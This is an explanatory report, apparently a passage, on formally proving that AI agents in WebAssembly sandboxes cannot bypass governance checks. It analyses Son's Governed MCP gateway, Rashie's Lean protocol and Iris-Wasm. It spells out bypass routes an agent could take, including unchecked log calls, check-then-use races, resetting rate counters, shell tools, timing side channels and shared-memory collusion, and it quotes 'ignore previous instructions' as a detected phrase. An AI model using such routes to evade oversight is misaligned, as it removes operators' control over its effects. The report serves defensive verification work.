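# Formal verification of WebAssembly sandboxes and of claims that AI agents cannot bypass their governance rules

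## What it means to say an agent cannot bypass its rules

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and other software carries them out. The model may choose badly, or it may follow an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page. Operators therefore often add a governance layer, which is software that decides whether an action the agent requests may take effect. An effect is any change or disclosure outside the place where the agent's code runs, such as a file write or a network request.

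That place is often a sandbox, an environment that cuts code off from the rest of the machine. Several agent systems build theirs with WebAssembly, a portable low-level code format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for speed and safe retries, in which agents write small programs that run in a WebAssembly sandbox and reach web services through a single function, CALL. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) uses a similar arrangement to control what agents do. In Son's operating system, the agent's code reaches its tools only through functions that the kernel supplies, and the kernel puts a rule check behind each function that has a side effect. Son concludes that "the agent cannot skip the check by design".

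Formal verification tries to establish claims such as "the agent cannot bypass its rules" by mathematical proof or exhaustive search, but this claim must first be made precise. It combines separate claims about a programming language, a compiler, the program that runs the sandbox, and the machine around it.

### How a WebAssembly module runs

A unit of WebAssembly code is called a module. The code inside the sandbox is the guest, and the program that runs the sandbox is the host. The host relies on a runtime, software that executes the guest's instructions, usually after compiling them to machine code. The W3C Community Group (2024), which develops the standard, lists design goals that include memory-safe, sandboxed execution and a full and precise definition of valid programs and their behaviour. The precise definition matters most for verification, because a proof about a program requires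 an exact definition of how the program behaves.

A guest keeps its data in linear memory, an array of bytes numbered from zero, which grows in pages of 65,536 bytes. Load and store instructions take an index into this array, never an address in the host's memory. If the array has L bytes, an access to k bytes at index i is legal only when i + k ≤ L. The runtime must enforce that limit, either by checking i + k against L before each access or by surrounding the array with address space that the hardware blocks access to. An illegal access causes a trap. According to the core specification from W3C, the web's standards body, a trap immediately aborts execution, and guest code cannot handle it.

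WebAssembly restricts function calls as tightly as memory accesses. Every function has a declared type, so a caller must supply the right number and kind of values. A guest can also choose a function at run time by giving an index into a table of function references, but the call traps if the index is out of range or the type does not match. The guest has no access to the call stack. According to the documentation of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, return addresses are stored in memory that only the runtime can reach, which prevents the old attack of overwriting a return address with an overlong input.

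Much of this discipline comes from validation, which checks the module before any of it runs. *Security Feature*, the documentation of the small runtime WAMR, describes a validator that requires valid function indices, calls that match their signatures, and functions that push and pop the number of values their types require. Validation cannot determine whether a memory access stays in bounds, because the index may depend on data that arrives later, so the runtime also needs bounds checks.

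WebAssembly has no instruction that opens a file or a network connection. To do either, a module must call functions supplied by the host. It declares these functions as imports, giving their names and types but not their code. The host supplies them at instantiation, when it turns the module into a running instance by setting up its memory and connecting each import to a host function of the declared type. If a function is missing, instantiation fails. CNCF's *WasmEdge Security Self-assessment*, a security review of another runtime, cites the specification's rule that a module can interact with its environment only by calling imported functions. In the terms of WASI's *Security*, which documents a standard set of system functions for WebAssembly, the module has no ambient authority. It starts with no permissions and the host grants each one, whereas an ordinary process on Linux or Windows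 inherits its user's permissions.

A small agent module shows the parts together. It reads a file of notes, sends the contents to a colleague's inbox and records what it read:

```
(module
  (import "host" "read_file"
    (func $read_file (param i32 i32 i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "host" "send"
    (func $send (param i32 i32 i32 i32) (result i32)))
  (import "host" "log"
    (func $log (param i32 i32)))
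  (memory (export "memory") 1)
  (data (i32.const 0)  "work/notes")
  (data (i32.const 16) "team-inbox")
  (func (export "run") (local $n i32)
    (local.set $n (call $read_file
      (i32.const 0) (i32.const 10)
      (i32.const 1024) (i32.const 4096)))
    (drop (call $send
      (i32.const 16) (i32.const 10)
      (i32.const 1024) (local.get $n)))
    (call $log (i32.const 0) (i32.const 10))))
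```

The module has one page of memory, with a file path at index 0 and a destination at index 16. When the host calls `run`, the guest calls `read_file` with four integers: where the path starts, how long it is, where to put the contents and how much room there is. `read_file` returns the number of bytes read. The guest then passes the destination and those bytes to `send`, and passes the path to `log`. Suppose the operator's rules let the agent read only files in the folder `work` and send only to `team-inbox`. This run obeys both rules.

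Validation does not help enforce either rule, because a permitted path and a forbidden one are both passed as a pair of integers. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* notes that the core specification deliberately leaves out how programs interact with their surroundings, so whoever writes the host decides what `send` does. `send` runs as ordinary host code with the host's privileges, and the guest's bounds checks do not apply to it. If the guest passes index 65,530 and length 10, the last four bytes lie beyond the end of the array, and `send` itself has to catch this.

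### The reference monitor

The idea that a rule check should be impossible to avoid dates back at least to Anderson's 1972 panel report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The United States Air Force had asked how people with different clearances could safely share one computer. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine and the ability to write programs for it. An agent whose code the operator does not trust is much like that user.

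Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must always be invoked; if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it with assurance that they have covered everything, since otherwise nobody can know that the other two requirements hold. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), equates being small with being capable of proof.

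One of Anderson's examples closely resembles a WebAssembly host. On a Honeywell computer of the time, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To do input or output, however, the program had to call the supervisor of the operating system, GCOS III, and most of the supervisor ran with that bounds check suspended. The supervisor was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse. Host functions are part of WebAssembly's security mechanism for the same reason, since bounds checks confine the guest but not the host code it calls. The second volume identifies the input/output interface and the system's service functions as the primary points of attack.

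Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder called the requirement of constant invocation "complete mediation", the name it still has. It means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and say the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They are also wary of designs that save time by remembering earlier verdicts. If a governance layer stores its approval of access to `work/notes` and the operator later withdraws the permission, the stored approval must be deleted too.

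Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In an agent's sandbox, the bounds checks and type discipline are the wall, the imports are the doors, and the governance layer is the guard. They describe preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. They also warn that a narrow focus on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can lead to false confidence in the whole system, and a WebAssembly sandbox is that kind of mechanism.

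### Five premises

The claim that an agent cannot bypass its rules depends on at least five premises. This division is the report's own, and others are possible.

1. Confinement: guest code can affect the outside only through its imports, according to the language definition.
2. Faithful runtime: the compiler and runtime execute guest code as the language definition prescribes.
3. Complete mediation: the governance layer checks every call to a host function with an effect before the effect happens, on the same arguments that the function then uses.
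4. Protected check: the agent cannot alter the check, its policy or its stored state.
5. No other route: the agent has no path to an effect outside the checked interface.

(Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" in another sense, for letting a borrowed program read data while preventing it from releasing any.)

Together, the premises imply the claim. Suppose the agent causes an effect. Since it has no other route, the effect came through the guest's interface to the host. Since the runtime is faithful, the guest did only what the language definition permits, so by confinement it could reach the outside only by calling an import. Complete mediation means that a check ran before the call took effect, on the same arguments that the host function used. The agent could not have altered the check, so it was the one the operator installed.

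McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, writes a conclusion of this kind as a formula of temporal logic, the logic of what holds over time:

□ ∀d. (effect_performed(d) → governance_checked(d))

The box means "at every moment of every run", and d ranges over the actions that an agent requests. The formula is slightly too weak as written, because a host function that runs the check, gets a denial and sends the message anyway would satisfy it. A complete statement has to add that a denial stops the action, as in McCann's design, where processing ends at the first failed check.

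The module above shows what happens when a single premise fails and the other four hold.

Confinement could fail even with a correct runtime if a future version of WebAssembly gained an instruction that opened a network connection directly. The module could then drop its import of `send` and transmit the notes itself, leaving the governance layer no call to check. WebAssembly has no such instruction, but it has hundreds of others, and a proof of confinement must show that no combination of them has the same result.

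A runtime can also break the guarantees of a sound language. For example, a miscompilation, a compiler error that makes machine code behave differently from the program it came from, could remove the bounds check from one kind of store instruction. The guest could then write past the end of its array and into the host's queue of outgoing messages, which comes after the governance layer's checks. A message would leave without any call to `send`. Son's argument explicitly excludes this case by assuming a correct implementation of Cranelift, the compiler that translates the agent's code.

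Complete mediation fails most easily when a developer overlooks a function, for example by putting checks on `read_file` and `send` but not on `log` because logging looks harmless. The guest can then pass the notes to `log` in place of the path, and if the log goes to an outside monitoring service, so do the notes. A subtler failure needs two guest threads that share memory. The governance layer reads the path at index 0, finds `work/notes` and approves. Before `read_file` reads the path again, the other thread overwrites it with `keys/admin`, which is also ten bytes long, so `read_file` opens a path that was never approved. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, and Son puts it out of scope for agents that run concurrently. The usual remedy is to copy the arguments into host memory once and have both the check and the function use the copy.

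A third rule, allowing no more than ten messages an hour, shows how the protected check can fail. If the host keeps the message count in the guest's linear memory, the guest can reset it to zero with an ordinary store instruction. That store is valid and in bounds, and every call to `send` still goes through the check, but the guest can exceed the limit.

The last failure happens outside the sandbox. Many agent frameworks offer the model several tools, and if one of them is a command shell that runs directly on the machine, the model can use it to send the notes. Anyone who checked only the WebAssembly module and its host functions would find nothing wrong. Son reports such routes, in which system calls outside the WebAssembly interface still reach resources without a check.

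Confinement is a property of the language, so one proof can cover everyone who uses the same version of WebAssembly, and a proof about a runtime can cover everyone who runs it. Complete mediation, the protection of the check and the absence of other routes depend on the combination of host and deployment. They must be established again for each new agent system, and adding a tool can break them.

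### Checked is not the same as right

All five premises can hold while the agent does harm. Suppose `work/notes` contains a password. The path is in the permitted folder and the destination is the permitted inbox, so the governance layer allows both calls, and everyone who reads that inbox gets the password. The agent did not bypass its rules, but either the rules or the governance layer's verdict was wrong.

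A verdict is correct if the check allows or denies the right action, and showing this takes different evidence from showing that an agent cannot avoid the check. Some rules are exact enough for proof. For example, one can prove that a function returns "allow" only when the destination equals `team-inbox`. "Dangerous" has no such exact definition, so developers test how well a check identifies dangerous requests. Son's governance layer uses a language model as part of its check, and it reached an F1 score of 0.789 on a benchmark of 101 requests, 37 of them dangerous. The F1 score combines the share of blocked requests that were dangerous with the share of dangerous requests that were blocked, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Proving that no agent can avoid the check would not change this score, and even a perfect score would not show that every tool goes through the check.

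### What each method can establish

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. A failed test proves that a flaw exists, but a passed test provides little evidence about untried inputs, and `read_file` alone has about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte paths. Attack exercises have the same limit. Anderson wrote that teams hired to break into a system can only reveal flaws, and that if they find none, its security remains unknown. Ordinary use reveals even less because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observe, normal users do not try improper access paths and so never notice that one is open.

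Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a finite model to test whether a stated property ever fails. TLA+, a language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a system by its possible starting states and the steps that lead from one state to the next. A model of the message limit might record a count from 0 to 10, whether a request is waiting, and a verdict of none, allow or deny. That makes at most 66 combinations, and a tool can check every reachable one. If the property fails, the tool prints the sequence of steps that led to the failure, which is often the most useful output. If the property holds, the tool has shown that no reachable state of this model violates it. Extending that result to larger models requires a further argument, and the governance layer's actual code may not match the model.

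Deductive proof derives a property from definitions and assumptions by logical steps, so it can cover infinitely many inputs or programs at once. For programs with memory, researchers often use separation logic, in which each assertion describes the part of memory that a piece of code owns. The formula P ∗ R means that P and R hold of two parts that do not overlap. The logic's central rule says that if a piece of code C takes memory from condition P to condition Q, then it also takes P ∗ R to Q ∗ R. Whatever R describes stays the same because C does not own it. If C is the guest and R describes the host's copy of the policy, a proof about the guest's own memory therefore also shows that the guest leaves the policy unchanged. But nobody knows the agent's code in advance, so the proof has to establish robust safety, a property of known code that holds whatever unknown and possibly hostile code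 it is linked with. The result has the form "for every guest, under these assumptions, the property holds". How far to believe it depends partly on who or what checked the steps. In a mechanised proof, a program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq or Lean, checks each step. McCann notes that the proofs in *Certified Purity* are pen-and-paper.

A refinement proof connects a specification to the code by showing that every step of the implementation either matches a step the specification permits or leaves the specification's state unchanged. If the specification never sends a message without a check, and the code refines it, the code never does so either. Anderson asked for this approach in 1972, with a proof that the model is secure followed by a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. The result depends on the specification being right, since code that refines a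 faulty specification may reproduce the fault. Secrecy needs extra care because it can involve comparing runs, as in "the output does not depend on the password", and refinement can lose such properties. It does preserve a property such as "no unchecked message", which concerns one run at a time.

Each of these proofs has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For a proof about the small module, it might include the compiler, the operating system, the processor, the proof assistant and the formal definition of WebAssembly, which could differ from what the runtime's developers intended. McCann lists five runtime components that the guarantee in *Certified Purity* depends on. Anderson's model assumed reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine and working hardware, and the report called for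 compilers to be certified free of hidden entry points or for their output to be checked independently. A project can shrink its trusted base by verifying a component it previously assumed was correct, such as the compiler, but it then relies on the formal description of the processor used in the new proof.

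## Governed MCP: an isolation argument without a proof

Son built the Governed MCP gateway into Anima OS, an experimental operating system for ordinary PCs. The kernel, the part of an operating system with full control of the machine, is the host and contains the governance layer. Son does not formally prove that an agent cannot bypass the governance check, but sets out the argument in enough detail to test. In July 2026, Son revised the argument's most important number.

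### Six layers in the kernel

Agents in Anima OS use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A server lists its tools and the arguments each one accepts, and the agent requests a tool by sending its name and arguments. The protocol does not require anyone to check the request before the tool runs.

Son's gateway checks each tool call in six layers, and a refusal at any layer ends the call. The first layer parses the request and compares it with the tool's declared arguments. The second compares the agent's trust tier with the minimum the tool requires, so an agent of unverified origin cannot run a shell command, whatever the arguments are. The third applies a rate limit, and the fourth searches for known attack phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The fifth consults a language model. The sixth applies twelve fixed policies,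 one of which stops agents of unverified origin from posting data to private network addresses. The gateway records each decision in a log where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected.

The kernel runs the language model once over a question about the request and, without having it write an answer, reads the model's scores for two possible replies, one meaning safe and the other dangerous. If the probability of "dangerous" is above 0.90, the gateway denies the call. Between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning and lets the call through. If the model is not running, the gateway denies every call. The other five layers and the log take 11.3 microseconds per call, while the model takes about a third of a second.

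### A check inside the agent's own process

Most existing guardrails are libraries that the agent program loads into its own process, where they share its memory and permissions. Son's examples include NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Hostile code in the same process can defeat such a library in at least three ways. It can access the network or the file system without calling the library. It can replace the checking function in memory with one that approves everything. It can also let the check run, then change the stored verdict before the rest of the program reads it.

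None of this requires a bug in the library, and improving the library would not prevent it, because the agent's code can write to any memory the library can. Skipping the call breaks complete mediation, while replacing the function or changing the verdict breaks the protected-check premise.

However, the argument applies only if the agent's own code runs in that process. In many agents, the model only produces text that names a tool, and a fixed program written by the developer parses the text and calls the tool. Such a model cannot overwrite anything in memory, so an in-process check can hold as long as no tool lets the model run code alongside the check. Son assumes the harder case, in which the agent controls the process, and this is the right assumption for agents that write and run their own programs.

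Moving the check into the kernel puts it out of the guest's reach, but most of the protection comes from the sandbox. The guest cannot touch the gateway's memory because bounds checks confine its loads and stores to its own linear memory. The same checks would protect a governance layer in an ordinary host program. The premise that the check is protected therefore depends on a faithful runtime. Son concedes that a boundary built on the processor's virtualization hardware is substantially harder to break, and recommends running the whole system inside a virtual machine when the attacker may know of compiler bugs.

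The premise also applies to everything the check reads. Anima OS loads its language model from a disk partition or a USB drive without verifying a signature, and Son warns that a substituted model would invalidate the check. Establishing the premise would therefore require showing that no agent can write to the model file.

### Three arguments for complete mediation

Son supports the claim of complete mediation with a static argument about the list of host functions, an argument about visibility in the Rust source code, and test results.

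The static argument starts from the fact that a WebAssembly guest can leave its sandbox only through its imports, so the registered host functions are all that needs to be examined on this interface. Anima OS registers 18 of them. Fifteen are basic functions for things such as files, networking and memory, and the other three are for MCP and list the tools, describe a tool and call a tool. The basic functions reach the gateway through one shared routine, and the tool-calling function enters it directly.

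Finding a call to the shared routine in a function's source code is not enough. The function must also make the call before the effect, stop if the answer is a denial, and use the same arguments that the gateway received. Son's first version describes the gateway as running before an operation "returns to the WASM sandbox", which would also be true of a function that wrote a file and called the gateway afterwards, before returning. A diagram caption puts the check before any host service runs, as the premise requires, but Son does not prove that any function's code follows this order.

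The list also contains a small discrepancy. If all fifteen basic functions and the tool-calling function go through the gateway, sixteen functions are checked and two are not, but Son's test harness reports fifteen checked functions and three that only read. The difference may be harmless, for example if one of the basic functions only reads, but Son does not explain it. An argument that relies on going through a list must classify every item.

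The visibility argument concerns the raw function inside the gateway that carries out a tool call. Son marks this function `pub(crate)` and puts a checked wrapper in front of it. Rust code is divided into units called crates, and the compiler allows calls to a `pub(crate)` function from anywhere in the same crate but rejects calls from other crates.

The compiler enforces the `pub(crate)` mark on every build, so this part of the case is machine-checked. But the check has little to do with the guest, which cannot refer to Rust functions by name and can call only what the host connects to its imports. The more likely danger is a host function that calls the raw version by mistake. `pub(crate)` prevents this only if the host functions are in a different crate from the gateway. Son calls the WebAssembly interface a crate, but its files and the gateway's are both under `boot/src`. In a conventional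 Rust project, that would put them in the same crate, and the compiler would accept the mistaken call.

Confining the raw function to the gateway's own module with one of Rust's narrower visibility modifiers would give a better guarantee, but only for effects that pass through that function. A host function that wrote to the disk through a driver would not break any visibility rule. Son also reports that a static analysis of the interface found no other entry point to the gateway. This is more relevant evidence than the visibility modifier, but it also covers only entry points, so it doesn't show that host functions can't bypass the gateway.

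For the empirical argument, Son's first version used a program to generate test paths from the definition of the WebAssembly interface. The program went through each host function's argument types and error branches and produced one path for every place where the function ends in a side effect, for a total of 123 paths, or about eight per function. A counter in the shared routine tracked visits, and the test passed if every path raised the counter exactly once.

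Such a list covers only the paths that its generator can produce. This generator started from the WebAssembly interface, so it could not produce a path that starts elsewhere. Searching source code can also miss paths. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of how well agent frameworks enforce their own controls, includes a tool that looks for direct calls to functions with effects. The tool cannot follow a call whose target the program chooses at run time or inspect third-party code. The study therefore presents it only as a way to make accidental bypass harder.

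Even on the paths it covers, a counter shows that the check ran but not that a denial stopped the action. One run through a path with one set of arguments is also weak evidence about runs with other arguments or with two threads at once.

An alternative is to make forgotten paths fail. In one configuration of *Stop Means Stop*, the operating system's kernel refuses every network connection from a tool's process except the one to the checking program. If a developer overlooks a call, it produces an error instead of bypassing the check. This protects only the kinds of connection that the kernel rule covers, but for those, nobody has to find every call first.

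### From 123 paths to 59

In the July 2026 revision, Son replaces the claim "123 paths, 100% mediated" with results from a rebuilt harness. The new harness counts each entry point as one path and covers more of the system: the host functions, the tools registered with the gateway, and the system calls available to programs in ring 3, the least privileged processor mode, where ordinary programs run.

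| Entry points | Total | Checked | No verdict needed | Reach a resource unchecked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-3 system calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no verdict are the three read-only host functions, two system calls that read only metadata, and five that touch no resource at all. Son says the gateway governs seven of the eight checked system calls and describes the other as "self-gated", which presumably means it performs its own check. The six unchecked calls are `put`, `fetch`, `kv_set`, `kv_get`, `send_msg` and `recv_msg`. Their names suggest that they store and retrieve data and exchange messages. Son plans to put them behind the gateway at a later milestone.

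The totals of 123 and 59 count different things, so the drop does not mean that 64 paths disappeared. The old list covered each host function in more detail. The new one covers more kinds of entry point but gives each host function only one line, so it could miss an unchecked error branch inside an otherwise checked function. For the MCP tools, the harness used dry runs, which obtain a verdict without executing the tool. Dry runs show that the gateway can reach a verdict on a request for each tool, but not that the tool runs only after that verdict.

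The old figure's main weakness was that it left out system calls. All 123 paths began at a host function, yet "100% mediated" suggests that everything an agent can do is checked. When Son counted system calls as well, six of the fourteen that reach a governed resource had no check. Complete mediation requires a check on every path, so a single exception would have refuted the claim for the system as a whole. Son now restricts the claim to host functions and MCP tools, and discloses the six exceptions in the abstract.

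How serious the exceptions are depends on whether an agent can make those system calls. According to Son's threat model, code in the WebAssembly sandbox cannot make system calls. If every agent runs there, the six calls matter only when a guest escapes or gets another program to act for it. But the harness lists the six calls among "agent-to-system paths". *Elastic Gang* (Son, 2026), a companion paper on how Anima OS shares processor cores, also describes agents that generate text by making a system call. That paper may be using "system call" loosely to mean a host function. But if some agents run as ordinary ring-3 programs, the premise that agents have no other route fails for them.

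*CONTINUITY* (2026) presents a design in which each protected effect requires a permit. It states explicitly that whoever deploys the system must list the protected effects and send every equivalent interface through the check. One test deliberately adds a direct alternative path, and the effect happens even though every permit mechanism on the normal path still works. In Anima OS, `fetch` would be an equivalent interface if it retrieves the same pages as the checked web-fetching tool.

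Even with a complete list of tools, some effects would be hard to detect. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the machine, on the grounds that a monitor at the point where a framework dispatches tools detects only the actions an agent declares. With a shell tool, for example, the gateway receives the text of a command and has to predict from that text which files the command will change.

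### What the argument leaves unproved

Son describes the argument as structural for the agent's documented interface and "not formal for the entire stack", and names many of the gaps. The largest gap is the assumption that the Cranelift compiler is correct. Son cites miscompilation bugs disclosed between 2021 and 2023 as evidence that it sometimes is not.

Trap handling is another gap. Son reports that after a trap, control returns to the module's own handler with no side effects in the host, and recommends verifying this again if WebAssembly's exception-handling proposals arrive. But under the core specification a guest cannot handle a trap, so either the wording is imprecise or this runtime departs from the standard. If it departs, a proof based on the standard would not apply to Anima OS without further work.

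A similar question arises at the start of a run, when a module might declare an import that is not on the list of host functions. The standard requires instantiation to fail, and Son expects the linker to reject the module, but this depends on Cranelift's resolver returning an error rather than an empty placeholder. A developer could test this with a module that imports a nonexistent function. The test would show how the resolver handles that module, though it would not be a proof.

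Besides races between check and use, Son excludes side channels, which convey information through something other than the content of a message. The gateway does not disguise how long a call takes or how large its arguments are. An agent could therefore encode a secret in the timing of permitted calls, each of which would pass the check, and anyone able to observe the timing could decode it. Agents that share a region of memory can also cooperate without the gateway detecting it, because it inspects their requests but not the data they exchange there.

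The kernel is part of the trusted base. The gateway runs in ring 0 with the rest of the kernel, which Son puts at about 194,000 lines of Rust, and the threat model excludes attacks on the kernel. Anderson judged the GCOS supervisor far too large to analyse, and this kernel is probably no smaller, since a line of Rust often compiles to several instructions. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, but kernel code has to suspend some of its rules to control hardware. Son calls the gateway verifiable because the harness enumerates and tests its paths, but that alone does not meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse completely.

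The language model enlarges the trusted base further. In *Elastic Gang*, Son explains that if a processor core joins the model's computation at the wrong moment, the model can produce wrong scores without crashing. The safety check reads those scores, so a scheduling error could change its verdict. Son tested two models and found that their output stayed identical while the set of cores changed, which is good evidence for the runs tested but again not a proof.

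### Mediated calls with the wrong verdict

Closing all these gaps would not correct the gateway's wrong decisions. On Son's benchmark, it stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous requests, and examined and approved the other seven. The F1 score of 0.789 implies that it also stopped nine of the 64 harmless requests.

The 81% catch rate is uncertain because it is based on so few dangerous requests, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 91%. The interval also depends on the requests being a random sample of what the gateway will face, but Son wrote and labelled them. No outside team has yet tried to defeat the gateway under controlled conditions, and an attacker who can try many phrasings would look for ones the gateway misses.

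Son describes a harmful command that the gateway missed. An agent asked to run a shell command that would hide every file in a web server's folder by renaming it. The command looked like routine tidying and contained no known attack phrase. The language model scored it as safe and the gateway allowed it, although it would have done damage in that folder.

An ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows that verdicts can get much worse while mediation stays the same. Without the language model, the F1 score falls from 0.789 to 0.357. Every request still goes through the gateway, so a harness that counts visits to the gateway would report the same coverage for both versions. Removing only the search for attack phrases slightly raises the score on this benchmark, to 0.805.

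### The Lean-Agent Protocol's "mathematically secure" sandbox

Rashie (2026) makes a much stronger claim for the same kind of sandbox in *Type-Checked Compliance*, calling WebAssembly a "mathematically secure sandbox". The paper proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a guardrail for AI agents in finance. An AI system called Aristotle translates a firm's written rules into Lean, and the protocol lets an action such as a trade proceed only if Lean can prove that the action complies. Both the agent's tools and the Lean checker would run in WebAssembly.

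The mathematics in the proposal concerns the trading rules. To support the claim about the sandbox, Rashie describes linear memory, the protected call stack and the lack of default permissions, and cites a post on the developer site dev.to, a post on Medium and WebAssembly's own security page. The paper contains no theorem about the sandbox and no sandbox tests. Rashie also does not name a runtime, so there is no specific compiler to check for correctness. The implementation plan introduces WebAssembly only in the second of three phases, after a trial in which the system reviews past actions.

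Rashie also writes that the protected call stack makes control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker diverts a program to code they choose, "mathematically impossible". WebAssembly does protect return addresses. But a guest may keep the index for a table call in its linear memory, where an attacker can use a bug in the guest to overwrite it and redirect the call to another function of the same type. The guest remains in its sandbox, but the attacker can change what it does, including which host functions it calls.

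A more serious problem is the claim that the sandbox would contain the damage if an attacker manipulated the translation from English into Lean. Rashie recognises that a bad translation could map a forbidden action to a permitted symbol, and that Lean would then approve it. But the protocol has the gateway forward approved requests out of the sandbox for execution, so a forbidden trade with a valid proof of the wrong statement would still reach the market.

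Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, also use Lean, but assume isolation. In their design, an agent must attach a proof to every tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. They prove that the agreed constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, provided that the agent can reach the outside world only through the tools in the contract. Whoever operates an Airlock still has to justify that condition for the actual sandbox, but only once for the system, not for each agent.

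## Iris-Wasm: proving isolation between WebAssembly modules in separation logic

Son, Rashie and Ciliberto's team all assume without proof that a guest can affect the outside only through its imports, a property called confinement. *Iris-Wasm* (Rao, Georges and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to proving this. It shows that unknown and possibly hostile WebAssembly code can affect another module only through the functions that module exports, and a proof assistant has checked every step.

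Iris-Wasm gives a method for proving that a particular module stays safe whatever unknown module the host links it with. It does not state confinement as a single theorem about the whole language, but the method rests on a general theorem about all validated modules, so most of the work is already done when someone applies it to a new case.

### A definition that a proof assistant can use

Rao and colleagues take their definition of WebAssembly from WasmCert-Coq, a translation of the 1.0 standard into the language of the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Its sister project, WasmCert-Isabelle, does the same for Isabelle, another proof assistant.

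The definition describes a running program by a store S, a frame F and a list of instructions. The store holds the functions, tables, memories and global variables of all the modules that the host has instantiated. The frame holds the running function's local variables and its module's instance, which lists the positions in the store that the module may use.

WebAssembly isolates modules by making their instructions refer to the store through the module's instance. For example, `global.get 2` looks up entry 2 in the instance's list of globals, finds a position in the store, say 17, and reads the variable there. Memory reads and writes and function calls work the same way. If a memory's position is missing from a module's instance, no instruction in that module can refer to that memory, whatever numbers the code computes. Legoupil, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Iris-MSWasm*, describe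 this indirection as the crux of WebAssembly's encapsulation.

It makes confinement plausible, but a module might still reach a memory indirectly. Modules can call each other's functions, tables can hold functions from several modules, and host functions can change the store. A proof has to cover every combination of these interactions.

### Owning memory in a proof

Rao and colleagues build their logic in Iris, a framework for separation logic inside Rocq. The logic's basic assertion about memory, which can be written n ↦[i] b, means that byte i of memory n has the value b and that whoever holds the assertion owns that byte. Ownership exists only in the proof. The separating conjunction ∗ joins assertions about parts that do not overlap, so nobody can own the same byte twice.

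Statements about code take the form wp es {w. Φ(w)}, where "wp" stands for weakest precondition. This means that the instructions es run safely and that, if they finish with a result w, the property Φ holds of w. "Safely" means that the program never gets stuck in a state where the language defines no next step. A trap counts as a safe result, and running forever is also safe.

Each instruction has its own proof rule. The rule for loading a value of type t from memory, in slightly simplified notation, is:

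```
F.inst.mems[0] = n  ∗  n ↦[i] bs  ∗  decode(t, bs) = v
                    ∗  ▷ Φ(v)     ∗  frame F
--------------------------------------------------------
wp [i32.const i; t.load]
   { w. Φ(w)  ∗  n ↦[i] bs  ∗  frame F }
```

The prover must supply the premises above the line. The running function has frame F, whose instance gives n as the position of the module's memory. The prover owns the bytes bs that start at index i of that memory, and those bytes represent the value v. The property Φ holds of v, but the triangle means that it need hold only one step later, which keeps circular definitions consistent. The conclusion below the line is that pushing i and then loading is safe, the result satisfies Φ, and the prover gets back the frame and the unchanged bytes. The rule covers only accesses within bounds, because nobody can own bytes that do not exist.

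Rao and colleagues derive every such proof rule from the WasmCert definition. The adequacy theorem turns a finished proof into a plain statement about runs of the program, so Iris and the proof rules are not part of the trusted base. Legoupil and colleagues explain that the trusted base consists of the part of Rocq that checks proofs, the runtime, and some assumptions about the host. The formal definition must also match the WebAssembly standard.

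### When the guest calls the host

Rao and colleagues make one change to the WasmCert definition to combine the guest's language with a separately defined host language. When a guest calls a host function, the call becomes an instruction named `call_host`, which records the function's type, identifier and arguments. The guest cannot take another step until the host replaces `call_host` with a result. Only the host can do this, and it may change the store in the process.

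In the logic, a waiting host call is one of the possible results w, stored with the code the guest has yet to run. A proof covers the guest up to the call, applies a rule from a second logic for the host, and then returns to the guest. This suits a governance layer because the arguments are explicit when control leaves the guest. For example, a rule about destinations becomes a condition on the arguments of `call_host`.

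The paper's host language has only five actions: do nothing, print, instantiate modules, call a WebAssembly function, and replace an entry in a function table. By replacing a table entry, a host function can change what later guest code does. In the paper's example, a library function `map` applies the function at a given table index to every element of a stack. A client calls `map` with index 0, where the table holds f0. The client then calls a host function that replaces f0 with f3, and repeats the same call to `map`. Each element x ends up as f3(f0(x)).

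The proof handles the change through ownership. The client owns an assertion that entry 0 refers to f0. The rule for the host action consumes that assertion and returns one that entry 0 refers to f3, so the prover can no longer use the outdated fact. A governance layer that called its check through a table would also need to account for changes to the table. If an agent could call a host function that modifies the table, it could replace the check without changing the policy.

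### What a new module owns

The WebAssembly standard specifies what instantiating a module must produce, and Rao and colleagues prove a lemma that expresses those requirements as ownership of resources. The prover supplies the assertions for everything the module imports and gets them back, along with new assertions for every function, table entry, global variable and byte of memory that instantiation creates. The lemma does not depend on any particular host language.

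A new memory therefore starts with one owner. If the module keeps its memory private, the prover can retain that ownership while the host instantiates any number of other modules.

### A specification for code nobody has read

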